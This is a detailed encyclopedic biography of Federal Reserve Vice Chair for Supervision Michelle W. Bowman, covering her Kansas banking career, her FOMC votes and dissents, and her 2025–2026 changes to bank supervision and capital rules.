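# Michelle W. Bowman: from Kansas bank commissioner to Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision

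## Education, Washington posts, a family bank and the Kansas commissioner's office

Michelle W. Bowman is an American lawyer, a former community banker and, since June 2025, the Vice Chair for Supervision of the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank. In that post she oversees the Federal Reserve's rules for banks and its examinations of them. According to the Federal Reserve's official biography, *Michelle W. Bowman, Vice Chair for Supervision* (2025), she is the third person to hold the post and has sat on the Board of Governors since November 26, 2018. Before joining the Board, she ran the state agency in Topeka that supervises Kansas banks, and before that she worked for seven years at a small bank that her family owns. She had already worked in Washington in the 1990s and early 2000s, when she held several jobs in Congress and in federal disaster and security agencies.

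### How the United States oversees its banks

The Board of Governors is the seven-member federal body that heads the Federal Reserve. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and a full term runs for 14 years. The terms end at two-year intervals, so one president would find it hard to choose the whole Board if governors served full terms, but they often leave early. The Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Richard Clarida and Michelle W. Bowman* (2018) records two senators' remarks on the subject at Bowman's first confirmation hearing, in May 2018. Robert Menendez of New Jersey remarked that such terms would "outlast this Administration and the next." Sherrod Brown of Ohio complained that the committee had never given two of President Obama's nominees a hearing, and that President Trump could therefore nominate six of the seven members. Someone who fills a vacancy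 serves only the rest of the departed governor's term, and Bowman was first appointed on that basis. Her present term is a full one and ends on January 31, 2034. Each governor also has a vote on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates.

Regulation and supervision are different jobs, though the same agencies usually do both. Regulation means writing the rules for banks, such as how much capital they must have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervision means examining individual banks. Examiners read a bank's loan files, question its managers and tell it what to correct. Outsiders can follow regulation far more easily than supervision, because agencies generally publish proposed rules for comment before adopting them, while most of what examiners find stays confidential.

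A community bank is a small bank that takes deposits and makes loans, usually in its own area. Definitions vary, but the law reserves a place on the Federal Reserve Board for someone who has worked in or supervised community banks, which it defines as those with less than $10 billion in assets.

American banks can choose a national or a state charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. Its federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. Bowman has worked in this system as an officer of a state-chartered bank, as the state supervisor and as a federal supervisor.

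### Law school, Congress and Homeland Security

Bowman was born in Honolulu in 1971 and studied at the University of Kansas from 1989 to 1993, earning a bachelor's degree in advertising and journalism, according to *Michelle Bowman*, a biography from the federal housing department (HUD). She graduated from law school at Washburn University in Topeka in 1996. The questionnaire she completed for the Senate Banking Committee (2018) gives the fullest account of her career up to then, listing each job with its dates. It includes a job that the official biographies omit, as a clerk at the Kansas Bankers Association, the state's bank trade group, which she began in 1994 while a law student.

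Bowman first worked in Washington in 1995 and 1996, as an intern and legislative correspondent for Senator Bob Dole, the Kansas Republican who won his party's presidential nomination in 1996. A legislative correspondent is a junior staff member who mostly answers constituents' letters about bills. From 1997 to 1999 she was an investigative attorney for the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, whose staff investigate the conduct of federal agencies. In 1999 she moved to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure as counsel to two subcommittees, one on highways and transit and the other on economic development, public buildings and emergency management. Subcommittee counsel draft legislation, prepare hearings and advise members on the law.

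In February 2002 Bowman joined the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) as director of congressional and intergovernmental affairs. A year later FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, where Bowman became a deputy assistant secretary for legislative affairs and a policy adviser to Tom Ridge, the first secretary. Part of her job was to set up the department's congressional affairs office, according to a Kansas governor's release in the Hays Post's *Council Grove woman appointed State Bank Commissioner*. In 2004 she spent some months as a management adviser in the international division of the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency before leaving government.

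These were legal, legislative and policy posts, and none involved examining a bank or setting an interest rate. Bowman described this to the Senate Banking Committee as "non-banking public policy work" that had supported her banking experience. She said she had done more than 15 years of it in the legislative and executive branches in Washington. But the jobs she listed, from 1995 to 2004, add up to about nine years, or about fourteen with the years in London that followed.

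In London she ran the Bowman Group, a consultancy in government and public affairs. Brown, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked for a full list of its clients, and Bowman named six for the years 2004 to 2009:

- the Industry and Parliament Trust, which arranges contact between businesses and legislators
- the British arm of Titan Corporation, an American defense contractor
- DKE Aerospace
- Patrick Mercer, then the Conservative opposition's spokesman on homeland security, through an advisory panel
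- Conservative Friends of America
- Localis, a think tank on local government

The work drew on her experience at Homeland Security and on party connections. She also served as chair and vice chair of Republicans Abroad in Britain between 2005 and 2009. None of the six is a bank.

Bowman had not written on economics either, and she entered "None" under published writings. Richard Clarida, an economist nominated for another seat who sat beside her at the 2018 hearing, listed pages of papers and articles.

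### Farmers & Drovers Bank

Bowman moved back to Kansas in 2010 and became a vice president of her family's bank, Farmers & Drovers Bank, in Council Grove, a town of about 2,300 people in the ranching country of the Flint Hills. Bowman (2018) told senators in *Statement of Michelle W. Bowman* that her great-great-grandfather, W.H. White, helped charter the bank in 1882. She was the third member of the family's fifth generation to work there.

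The bank is small even for a community bank. In 2017 it had $181 million in assets, less than a fiftieth of the $10 billion limit in the law on the Board's membership. It was also heavily capitalized. Brown said at the hearing that its leverage ratio, or core capital as a share of total assets, had stayed well above 20 percent while she worked there, which he reckoned was five times what the rules required.

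Bowman, a vice president of the bank, joined its board of directors in 2011 and also served as trust officer and compliance officer. A trust officer manages property that the bank holds for others, such as an estate. A compliance officer makes sure the bank follows the law, from mortgage disclosures to reports of suspicious transactions. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, and the years of new rules that followed made the compliance job much bigger. Bowman called it her "most challenging role" at the bank. She accepted that the crisis had exposed weaknesses that needed attention, but said she had seen first-hand how the resulting rules put community banks at a disadvantage.

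Her argument is based on fixed costs. A bank has to read a new rule, change its forms and train its staff whether it makes fifty loans a year or fifty thousand, so the same requirement takes a larger share of a small bank's time and income. Bowman concluded that regulators should tailor their rules and examinations to a bank's size, complexity and risk, a principle she has repeated ever since.

Bowman described helping small-business customers write business plans strong enough to support a loan application. She led the local chamber of commerce, sat on the town's economic development committee and was treasurer of the county Republican committee. Between 2010 and 2017 she belonged to the Kansas Bankers Association and the American Bankers Association, and she took part in the industry's lobbying by speaking to federal elected officials about bills that the two groups supported.

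### Kansas State Bank Commissioner

Deryl Schuster, another former community bank executive, stepped down as commissioner on November 1, 2016, after two and a half years (Denoyer, 2016, *Governor Sam Brownback Announces Departure of State Bank Commissioner*). In Kansas the governor appoints the commissioner and the state senate confirms the appointment. Governor Brownback, a Republican, named Bowman that December and praised her "wealth of banking experience and knowledge from the public sector." The senate confirmed her 40 to 0 on January 31, 2017 (Kansas Legislature, 2017, *Appointment*). She was the first woman appointed and confirmed to the office, according to a White House biography that the Office of Senator Jerry Moran (2018) reproduced.

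The Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner regulates every state-chartered bank and trust company in Kansas. It also covers mortgage businesses, money transmitters, credit service organizations and supervised lenders, which are nonbank companies that make consumer loans under a state license. The office is one of two regulators for the banks and the main regulator for many of the nonbank firms.

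The commissioner or the commissioner's staff must visit each bank and trust company at least once every 18 months, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Examination of banks and trust companies; other reports*. They may also visit whenever the commissioner thinks it necessary, and may question directors, officers and employees under oath. Because a federal agency examines the same banks, the commissioner may accept an examination report from the FDIC, a regional Federal Reserve Bank or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending rules, according to Justia's *2015 Kansas Statutes* (2015). This means state and federal examiners need not repeat each other's work.

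The commissioner had less freedom over rules than over examinations. Under the statute in force that year, in Justia's *Adoption of rules and regulations; approval of board* (2017), the commissioner had to submit banking regulations to the State Banking Board and could file them only after the board approved them. The board therefore had more power over these regulations than the governor's release suggested when it described the board as an adviser.

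The office's list of banks included the state-chartered Farmers & Drovers, so Bowman now headed the agency that supervised her family's bank. She had left its staff and board in January 2017. In written answers to the Senate Banking Committee in 2018, she disclosed that she still held bank shares in her own name and that two family trusts contained bank stock, but she did not name the bank or banks. The Federal Reserve Act forbids governors to own such stock. Bowman promised to sell the shares and to have lawyers rewrite the trusts, under a provision of Missouri law, so that neither she nor her heirs would benefit from them. She also said she had no plans to return to the family bank after leaving the Board.

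Kansas gave her material for the argument about small banks. She told the Senate Banking Committee that the banks under her office ran from one with $7 million in assets and three employees up to one with $3.2 billion, and that all of them counted as community banks. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina guessed that about a third of the three-person bank must be at work on compliance. "Probably 100 percent of the time," Bowman replied. She also pointed to consolidation. The country had seen just over 250 community bank mergers in the previous year, 16 of them in Kansas, where she had just over 200 banks to supervise. (She did not say how many of the 16 involved state-chartered banks.)

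Bowman said only that regulatory burden was part of the reason for the mergers. Brown produced a chart showing that the number of community banks had been falling since 1981, with no sharper drop after Dodd-Frank. The two positions are compatible, because a rule can be a heavy burden on a bank with three employees without doing much to speed up a decline that began three decades earlier. But the chart is evidence against the stronger claim, which Tillis came close to making, that the post-crisis rules drove small banks out of business.

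Bowman's own decisions as commissioner are much harder to establish. The clearest evidence is a report in The Kansas Banker (2018), the bankers association's magazine, that she had outlined a reorganization of the office at an industry conference early that year. The reorganization was meant to make the office more efficient and improve its service to state-chartered banks, but the magazine gave no details of staffing or cost. The Kansas Banker (2017) reported that she had spoken at the same conference a year earlier, when she was new to the job, about regulatory policy for community banks. Both audiences were mostly people she supervised or had until recently worked alongside.

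State records describe the office's work but not Bowman's personal role in it. In February 2018 the state senate passed, with 39 votes in favor, a bill on trust companies and on the powers, duties and experience of certain employees of the office (Kansas Legislature, 2018). The office also requested Senate Bill 18, which would have kept the annual reports of licensed mortgage companies confidential while allowing the state to publish combined figures. A representative of the office testified for the bill, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. A list from the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner includes guidance it issued to banks on savings promotions in 2017 and, in 2018, on the size of commercial property loan above which a bank needs a formal appraisal. These are routine subjects for a state regulator, and any commissioner might have handled them in much the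 same way.

Her public record as commissioner is thin partly because examination findings, the office's main product, are confidential, and partly because her tenure was short. Banks were due a visit every 18 months, so her nearly 22 months in charge allowed little more than one full round of examinations. That is not long enough for outsiders to judge whether the state's banks had become safer or their examinations better. While commissioner, she also served as vice chair of the legislative committee of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state regulators, and discussed state banking issues with federal elected officials in 2017 and 2018.

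President Trump nominated her to the Board of Governors in April 2018, when she had been commissioner for less than 15 months. She kept the Kansas job while the Senate considered the nomination. After the vote that November, the Sunflower State Journal's *Senate confirms Kansas bank commissioner to Fed board* reported that she would stay in Topeka until November 23 and that her deputy, Tim Kemp, would then take over. She joined the Board on November 26.

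## Federal Reserve governor since 2018: the community bank seat and the voting record

Trump nominated Bowman for what bankers and journalists call the community bank seat. The name comes from a sentence Congress added to a terrorism insurance bill in January 2015.

### The 2015 requirement

Section 109 of the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2015* amended the Federal Reserve Act to require that at least one governor have "demonstrated primary experience working in or supervising community banks" with less than $10 billion in assets. Any of the Board's seven seats can go to the person who meets this requirement, so the "community bank seat" is not a separate position. That person has the same vote as the other governors and no legal duty to speak for small banks. Section 109 sets no deadline or penalty and does not define "primary."

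The community bank seat had support in both parties. Its first sponsor was Senator David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. Lawmakers and community bankers complained that rules written after the financial crisis overburdened small lenders, according to Insurance Journal's *Terrorism Insurance Bill Tagged with Community Bank Provision* (2014). Many members of Congress also thought Wall Street had too much influence at the central bank and hoped a community banker would temper it. The Senate added the seat requirement to an earlier version of the terrorism insurance bill by voice vote, although Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, had discouraged it at a hearing, American Banker reported. That Congress ended before the bill became law. In January 2015 the House passed the bill again by 416 to 5, according to CU Times (2015), and it became law within a week.

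Nearly four years went by before anyone met the requirement. In 2015, President Obama nominated Allan Landon, a former chief executive of Bank of Hawaii, which was larger than the law's limit, and Kathryn Dominguez, an economist. The Senate Banking Committee, then controlled by Republicans, never gave either of them a hearing, as Senator Brown complained in 2018. President Trump's first choice, Randal Quarles, a lawyer and investor, joined the Board in October 2017. The law permitted his appointment because it applies to the Board as a whole, not to each appointment.

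Bowman had worked in a community bank, Farmers & Drovers Bank, and supervised community banks as Kansas commissioner, the two kinds of experience the law mentions. Whether this was her "primary" experience depends on how one reads the word. By April 2018 she had spent about eight years in these roles, after fourteen in government and consulting, so community banking was her main occupation of the 2010s but did not take up most of her working life. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, called her background "tailor-made" for the job, The Bond Buyer reported.

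### Two appointments

Trump announced Bowman's nomination on April 16, 2018, to fill the rest of a term that ran to January 31, 2020. Stanley Fischer, the Board's former vice chair, had left the seat in October 2017. At her hearing that May and in written questions afterwards, senators asked mostly about the regulatory burden on small banks, but also about her London clients and her bank shares.

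The main objection on the Senate floor came from Sherrod Brown, who argued on November 15 that she would "help unravel Wall Street reform" and let big banks do as they liked, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Michelle Bowman* (2018). He also repeated his complaint about Obama's nominees. The Senate confirmed her that day, 64 to 34. Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican to vote against her. Thirteen Democrats voted for her according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate approves Trump nominee Michelle Bowman for Fed governor*, or 14 according to The Hill's *Senate confirms Bowman to Fed board*.

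Then-Chair Jerome Powell swore her in on November 26. "Community bankers nationwide are wildly pleased," a lobbyist for the Independent Community Bankers of America said in Bloomberg's *Community Bankers Look to New Fed Governor for Relief* (2018).

She had only 14 months of Fischer's term to serve, so the White House announced in April 2019 that Trump would nominate her again, this time for a full term. The Senate confirmed her on September 12 by 60 to 31, with the support of 49 Republicans and 11 Democrats, and Paul was again the only Republican to vote against her, according to the Associated Press' *Senate approves Trump nominee Bowman for Federal Reserve* (2019). Her support held steady at about 65 percent of those voting, though nine senators missed the second vote and two missed the first. She was reappointed on January 23, 2020, and took the oath for her current term a week later.

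### Votes on bank rules before 2025

By her second confirmation, Bowman had voted for every rule the Board had proposed or adopted except one, according to regreport.info's *Senate confirms Bowman to Fed Board through January 2034* (2019). The exception was a proposal for a simpler capital measure for community banks, which the Board issued six days after she arrived. In October 2019 she voted with a 4–1 majority to ease capital and liquidity rules for many banks below the very largest. Quarles, then Vice Chair for Supervision, also favored tailoring.

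The dissents came after Michael Barr, President Biden's choice for vice chair for supervision, took over in July 2022. Three large regional banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in spring 2023. Barr's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly blamed the looser approach of 2019.

In July 2023 the Board voted 4–2 to propose higher capital requirements for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The proposal would have implemented the last part of an international agreement made after the 2008 crisis. It limited banks' use of their own models to calculate their capital needs, and the regulators estimated that it would raise requirements for the affected companies by about 16 percent in total. Barr and the majority argued that banks' models had understated some risks and that the recent bank failures had shown the value of holding more capital. Bowman and Christopher Waller, another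 Trump appointee, voted against the proposal. She argued that the regulators had not shown that the benefits justified the drawbacks, which would include less lending and a shift of business to less regulated firms. She also objected to applying similar requirements to banks of very different sizes. The regulators never adopted this version and proposed a replacement in 2026.

She alone opposed two measures that October. The first was a rewrite of the rules under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that has regulators grade banks on how well they serve their whole communities, including poorer neighborhoods. Under the old rules, which dated from 1995, regulators assessed banks mainly in the areas around their branches. The majority wanted to account for online lending, and the Board approved the new rules 6–1. Bowman found them too complicated and too expensive for what they would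 achieve. Banks with at least $2 billion in assets counted as "large" under the new rules, so a regional lender would have shared a category with banks a thousand times its size. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rules in March 2024, holding that the banking groups suing were likely to show that the regulators had exceeded their authority.

The next day the Board proposed, also by 6–1, to lower the cap on the fee merchants pay a customer's bank on each debit-card purchase. By law the fee must be reasonable and proportional to the bank's cost. The Board had set the cap in 2011 at 21 cents plus a small percentage of the purchase, and banks' average processing costs had since fallen by about half. The proposal would have cut the 21 cents to 14.4 cents. Bowman argued that some banks would no longer cover their costs, so customers could lose cheap accounts.

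Brown had predicted that Bowman would side with big banks, and these votes give the prediction some support. The capital proposal did not apply to any community bank, and the debit-card cap exempts banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Only the reinvestment rules directly affected the kind of bank she had worked in. But she objected each time on much the same grounds, that regulators were imposing uniform requirements without showing that the benefits exceeded the costs. She had made that argument in Kansas about banks with a handful of employees, though very large banks can use it just as well.

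### Interest rates

The FOMC has twelve votes, seven for the governors and five for presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. It sets a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate banks charge each other for overnight loans, which influences borrowing costs throughout the economy. Congress has given it two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. The FOMC defines stable prices as 2 percent annual inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Officials also watch "core" PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy because their prices jump around.

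Bowman described her votes in a speech in Iceland, *A framework for practical monetary policy decision making* (2026). She supported three quarter-point cuts in 2019, steep increases in 2022, smaller ones in 2023, and then holding rates steady until mid-2024. She mostly sided with those who worried about inflation in these years, and she recalled warning in 2021 that price pressures would take longer to subside.

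Bowman first dissented on September 18, 2024, when the FOMC began lowering rates with a half-point cut and she preferred a quarter-point cut. Bloomberg (2024) reported that no governor had dissented since 2005. The majority had gained confidence that inflation was moving toward 2 percent and saw the risks to its employment and inflation goals as roughly balanced. In her *Statement by Governor Michelle W. Bowman* (2024), she argued that core inflation was still above 2.5 percent, that the labor market was near full employment, and that a large cut might look like "a premature declaration of victory." She supported another cut that November because it was gradual, but said that progress on inflation seemed to have stalled, according to FXStreet (2024).

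On July 30, 2025, she dissented in the other direction, voting with Waller for a quarter-point cut when the FOMC held its target at 4.25 to 4.5 percent. In her *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle W. Bowman* (2025), she conceded that unemployment was historically low but said that growth had slowed, companies were hiring less, and most new jobs were in a few industries such as health care. She argued that if demand stayed weak, companies would start to lay people off, and the FOMC would then have to cut rates faster. She estimated that without the new tariffs, core prices would have risen by less than 2.5 percent over the year to June.

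The reasoning about tariffs is standard among central bankers. A tariff raises the price of an imported good once, so annual inflation is higher for twelve months and then drops back, unless people come to expect more inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. Waller made the same case in *Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2025), provided that expectations stay anchored. Most of the FOMC preferred to wait. The committee then cut rates in September, October and December by a total of three-quarters of a point, and Bowman voted for each cut.

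In 2026 a conflict in Iran pushed up energy prices. Total PCE inflation reached 3.8 percent in April, and core inflation reached 3.3 percent. Bowman said in Iceland that the FOMC should look through the increase as long as its commitment to 2 percent inflation remained credible. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed’s Bowman Says Too Soon to Judge Inflation Impact of War* (2026) reported that she also supported keeping a phrase in the FOMC's statement that suggested further rate cuts, while a growing number of her colleagues wanted to signal that a rate increase was just as likely.

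By September the case for waiting had weakened. Core inflation was about 3.4 percent in August and unemployment had fallen to 4.1 percent (Federal Reserve, *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2026). On September 16 Bowman joined the FOMC's 12–0 vote to raise rates (Federal Reserve, 2026), the first increase since 2023. In October she voted with the majority to hold rates at 3.75 to 4 percent. Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump has tried to fire, and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, dissented because they wanted another increase (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026).

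In her latest remarks on inflation, at the Council on Foreign Relations on November 10, Bowman estimated that core inflation had reached 3.3 percent in October. She attributed about a quarter of the excess over 2 percent in the year to September to each of tariffs, energy and demand related to artificial intelligence, and much of the rest to older price shocks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Says Core PCE Inflation Could Ease Toward 2% Next Year* (2026). On her figures, each of the three added roughly a third of a percentage point. She thought inflation could move closer to 2 percent in 2027 as these pressures faded, and said the FOMC had to weigh the benefit of higher rates against the harm to industries that depend on borrowing. But she acknowledged that the October price data had raised the risk of longer-lasting inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Bowman Says October CPI Raises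 Risk Inflation Will Cool More Slowly* (2026).

She also worried about how companies are paying for the AI boom. AI-related debt was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, she said, and leases, contracts and guarantees could total more than three times that amount. If AI revenues disappoint, share prices could fall sharply and the companies could find it harder to borrow.

### Was the change political?

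The two dissents could be read as politically motivated. Bowman opposed a large rate cut seven weeks before an election, when a Democrat was president, but opposed waiting to cut rates when Trump, who wanted them lower, had just made her Vice Chair for Supervision. By October 2025 she was one of five candidates to succeed Powell as chair, a job that went to Kevin Warsh.

After her July dissent, Bowman wrote that the FOMC's approach should be "consistent over time." Pringle (2025), in *One FOMC dissenter might have just called out the Fed*, read this as a possible rebuke to her colleagues, who had cut rates by half a point in September 2024 but now opposed a quarter-point cut.

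The table gives the figures for the votes in question. Those for 2024 and 2025 are as first published.

| Meeting | FOMC decision | Bowman's preference | Core PCE inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cut by half a point | Cut by a quarter | 2.6% (July) | 4.2% (August) |
| July 2025 | Hold | Cut by a quarter | 2.8% (June); under 2.5% without tariffs, by Bowman's estimate | 4.1% (June) |
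| September 2026 | Raise by a quarter | Raise by a quarter | 3.4% (August, staff estimate) | 4.1% (August) |

The published numbers do not explain the change. Core inflation was slightly higher in July 2025 than at her first dissent, and unemployment was slightly lower. Her case depended on excluding the effect of tariffs from inflation and on a forecast that the labor market would weaken. She had made no comparable adjustment in 2024. That November, she attributed the lack of progress on inflation partly to demand for affordable housing, but still counted the resulting price increases as inflation. The two can fairly be treated differently, since a tariff raises prices once and a housing shortage can keep raising them. Her views on how tight policy was are harder to reconcile. In November 2024 she suspected that rates were closer to neutral, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains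 the economy, than her colleagues thought. Eight months later the target was only a quarter of a percentage point lower, and she called it "moderately restrictive."

The forecast, however, turned out well. Unemployment averaged about 4.4 percent in the second half of 2025. Fox Business' *Fed governor maintains outlook for three interest cuts in 2025* (2025) reported that in August she still expected three cuts that year, and the FOMC made three. She had also wanted a quarter-point cut both times she dissented, so the contrast between the dissents is partly due to what the majority did.

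Bowman's vote for the September 2026 rate increase is the best evidence that loyalty to Trump does not fully explain her record. The Fed raised rates seven weeks before the midterm elections, despite Trump's demands for a cut (Rugaber, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes key rate for 1st time in 3 years*). The increase also fits the rule she had set out in Iceland, that the FOMC should focus on whichever goal it is missing by more. But the vote was unanimous and led by the chair Trump had chosen, so it carried less political risk for her than a lone dissent would have.

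Since 2024, Bowman has become willing to treat more inflation as temporary. In 2025 she discounted the effect of tariffs. By May 2026 she was also discounting energy prices and an unusual jump in software prices, and by November she could attribute most of the excess inflation to one shock or another. Each adjustment has a reasonable argument behind it, but together they make it hard to say what inflation rate would persuade her that policy was too loose. The inflation of 2021 and 2022, which she was early to take seriously, also began with shocks that many forecasters expected to pass. None of this establishes a political motive, since an official who had become more worried about jobs could have cast the same votes, and the rise in unemployment later in 2025 gave her some reason to worry.

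## Vice Chair for Supervision: the 2025 appointment and the changes to bank oversight

As a governor under Barr, Bowman could vote against bank rules but not stop them. As Vice Chair for Supervision, she still has only one of the Board's seven votes. But she directs the staff who draft the rules and oversee examinations, so she largely decides which proposals reach the Board.

### The powers of the office

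Congress created the post in the Dodd-Frank Act. The president chooses a member of the Board to serve a four-year term as vice chair, subject to Senate confirmation. The act requires the vice chair to recommend policy on bank supervision and regulation, oversee the supervision of the firms the Board regulates, and testify to Congress twice a year.

The word "oversee" can be interpreted in different ways. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that, of the four people who have held the post or performed its functions, three described its authority as executive and one as federated. Executive authority would put the vice chair in charge, while federated authority would be spread across the Board and the regional Reserve Banks, whose employees do most of the examining.

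The vice chair can set examiners' priorities and order reviews of past work without a Board vote. A regulation needs a majority of the Board, because the Federal Reserve Act does not let the Board delegate rulemaking. Some changes also need the cooperation of other agencies. The Fed, the OCC and the FDIC each write capital rules for the banks they supervise, and they usually act together so that similar banks face similar requirements. CAMELS, the rating system that examiners use, also involves state regulators, through a council that Bowman chairs.

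### From Barr to Bowman

Barr's term as vice chair was due to run until July 2026, but in January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, he announced that he would give up the title by the end of February. He said a dispute over the post could distract the Fed from its work. Because he stayed on as a governor, the Board had no vacancy, and Trump had to choose the next vice chair from its existing members.

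Trump nominated Bowman on March 24, according to the Federal Reserve's *Michelle W. Bowman sworn in as Vice Chair for Supervision* (2025). At her Senate Banking Committee hearing in April, she promised to commission an outside review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026). The Senate confirmed her on June 4 by 48 to 46, a much narrower margin than in 2018 or 2019, and Powell swore her in on June 9. Her term as vice chair ends on June 9, 2029. By October 2025, she was also one of the five candidates for Fed chair.

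### What examiners look for

Bowman moved first on supervision, where she needed the fewest votes. In October 2025 the Fed adopted supervisory operating principles that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, which can threaten a bank's survival, and to spend less effort on procedures and paperwork. Bowman said in *Modernizing financial regulation* (2026), a speech in London, that the Fed had never before disclosed the principles behind its supervision.

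The principles most affect the matter requiring attention (MRA), the formal notice that a bank must correct a stated problem. Examiners should now issue MRAs only for problems that affect a bank's safety and soundness, and should judge those problems by measurable factors. They can record lesser concerns as "supervisory observations."

Staff also reviewed every outstanding MRA. In her June 2026 testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, *Supervision and regulation* (2026), Bowman said that many cited faults in procedure or documentation, and that others held ordinary banks to the practices of the largest. Outsiders cannot check this, because MRAs are confidential. Procedural faults can also matter, because a bank that cannot document how it measures interest-rate risk may not know how much risk it has.

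Bowman also planned to cut the Board's Division of Supervision and Regulation by about 30 percent, to roughly 350 people by the end of 2026. The plan covers the division in Washington, but most examiners work for the Reserve Banks. By September 2026 she had moved to make the cut, according to Liezel Once (2026) in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*.

The CAMELS revision is still a proposal. Examiners rate a bank from 1, the best, to 5 on each of six components and overall, and the system has changed little since 1979. The proposal would replace subjective judgments about management with measurable factors. This would make ratings easier for banks to predict, but bad management can be obvious to an examiner before it shows up in any ratio.

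On October 6, 2026, Bowman announced a reorganization that affects bank examiners. The twelve Reserve Banks now supervise banks in their own districts under policies set in Washington. Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that she plans to replace this arrangement with five regions that follow state lines. Each region will have a head responsible for all its supervision. Reserve Bank employees will still do the work, but the Reserve Bank presidents will no longer oversee it in the same way, according to Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Bowman also wants to reduce the number of committees, which she said had delayed decisions and given everyone an excuse for not acting.

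Some states, including Missouri, lie in two Federal Reserve districts, so regions that follow state lines should make it easier to work with state bank commissioners (Bowman used to be one). The plan also moves power toward Washington. If each regional head answers to the vice chair, the plan adopts the executive view of the office, and a future vice chair who wanted tougher supervision would inherit the same chain of command.

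### Capital, stress tests and size thresholds

In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC eased a capital requirement for small banks. The community bank leverage ratio lets a qualifying bank compare its core capital with its total assets and skip the usual calculations, which weight each asset by its risk. Congress told regulators in 2018 to set the requirement between 8 and 10 percent. The agencies lowered it from 9 percent to 8 and gave banks that fall short four quarters to recover instead of two.

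A bank the size of Farmers & Drovers in 2017, with $181 million in assets, needs

- at 9 percent, 0.09 × $181 million = about $16.3 million in qualifying capital
- at 8 percent, 0.08 × $181 million = about $14.5 million

The difference is about $1.8 million. The $16.3 million in capital that used to support $181 million in assets can now support about $204 million. Farmers & Drovers would have gained nothing, since it already held over $36 million, a ratio of more than 20 percent. The change helps banks near the old threshold, including those that were just below it and had to use the full risk-based rules.

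The main change finalized for large banks is to the stress tests, in which the Fed estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession. The result helps set the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. Under a rule the Board adopted on September 30, 2026, the Fed will publish details of its models and scenarios for comment every year and average the results of the two latest tests. If a bank's projected loss rose from 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets to 5 percent, its buffer would reflect a 4 percent loss. Bowman argues that disclosure lets outsiders find weaknesses in the models and helps banks plan. Wallstreetcn reported that the vote was 6–1 and that the dissenter warned the changes would make banks less resilient.

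The capital rules that the three agencies proposed in March 2026 replace the 2023 plan that Bowman voted against. The largest banks now calculate their risk-based requirements in two ways and must meet the higher result. The proposal would require only one calculation. It would also lower the capital requirements for mortgage lending and servicing, in the hope of bringing that business back to banks, whose share of new mortgages fell from about 60 percent in 2008 to about 35 percent in 2023. A companion proposal would recalculate the surcharge on the eight largest and most connected US banks and tie it to economic growth. Bowman says staff judged each requirement on its merits and did not work backward from a target for total capital.

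She also argues that a fixed size threshold for applying bank rules, such as $10 billion, catches banks that are smaller in real terms each year as prices and the economy grow. The Board is preparing a proposal to adjust the thresholds in its own regulations every five years. In September 2026, the agencies finalized a separate change that Congress had ordered in a housing law. Banks below $6 billion, up from $3 billion, can qualify for an examination every 18 months.

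| Change | What it needs | Status on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory operating principles | Internal decision | In effect since fall 2025, since refined |
| 30% cut in the Board's supervision staff | Internal decision | Under way |
| Review of outstanding MRAs | Internal decision | Findings reported in June 2026 |
| Five supervisory regions | Reorganization of the Board's and Reserve Banks' work | Announced October 2026 |
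| Stress-test changes | Board vote | Final |
| Higher thresholds in the Fed's own rules | Board vote | Proposal in preparation |
| Community bank leverage ratio of 8% | Fed, OCC and FDIC | Final |
| 18-month examinations up to $6 billion | Fed, OCC and FDIC | Final |
| Capital rules of March 2026 | Fed, OCC and FDIC | Proposed |
| Surcharge on the largest banks | Board vote | Proposed |
| CAMELS revision | Federal and state regulators | Proposed |

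### Two accounts of Silicon Valley Bank

Much of Bowman's case for changing supervision depends on why SVB failed on March 10, 2023. The financial causes are undisputed. The bank grew fast on deposits from venture capital firms and the start-ups they backed, and 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates, while customers were spending their cash. When the bank sold securities at a $1.8 billion loss and looked for new capital, depositors ran. They withdrew $40 billion in a day, according to a letter to Bowman that the Senate Banking Committee published.

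Barr and Bowman both blame the bank's managers and say that Fed examiners were too slow to force a remedy, but they disagree about why the examiners were slow.

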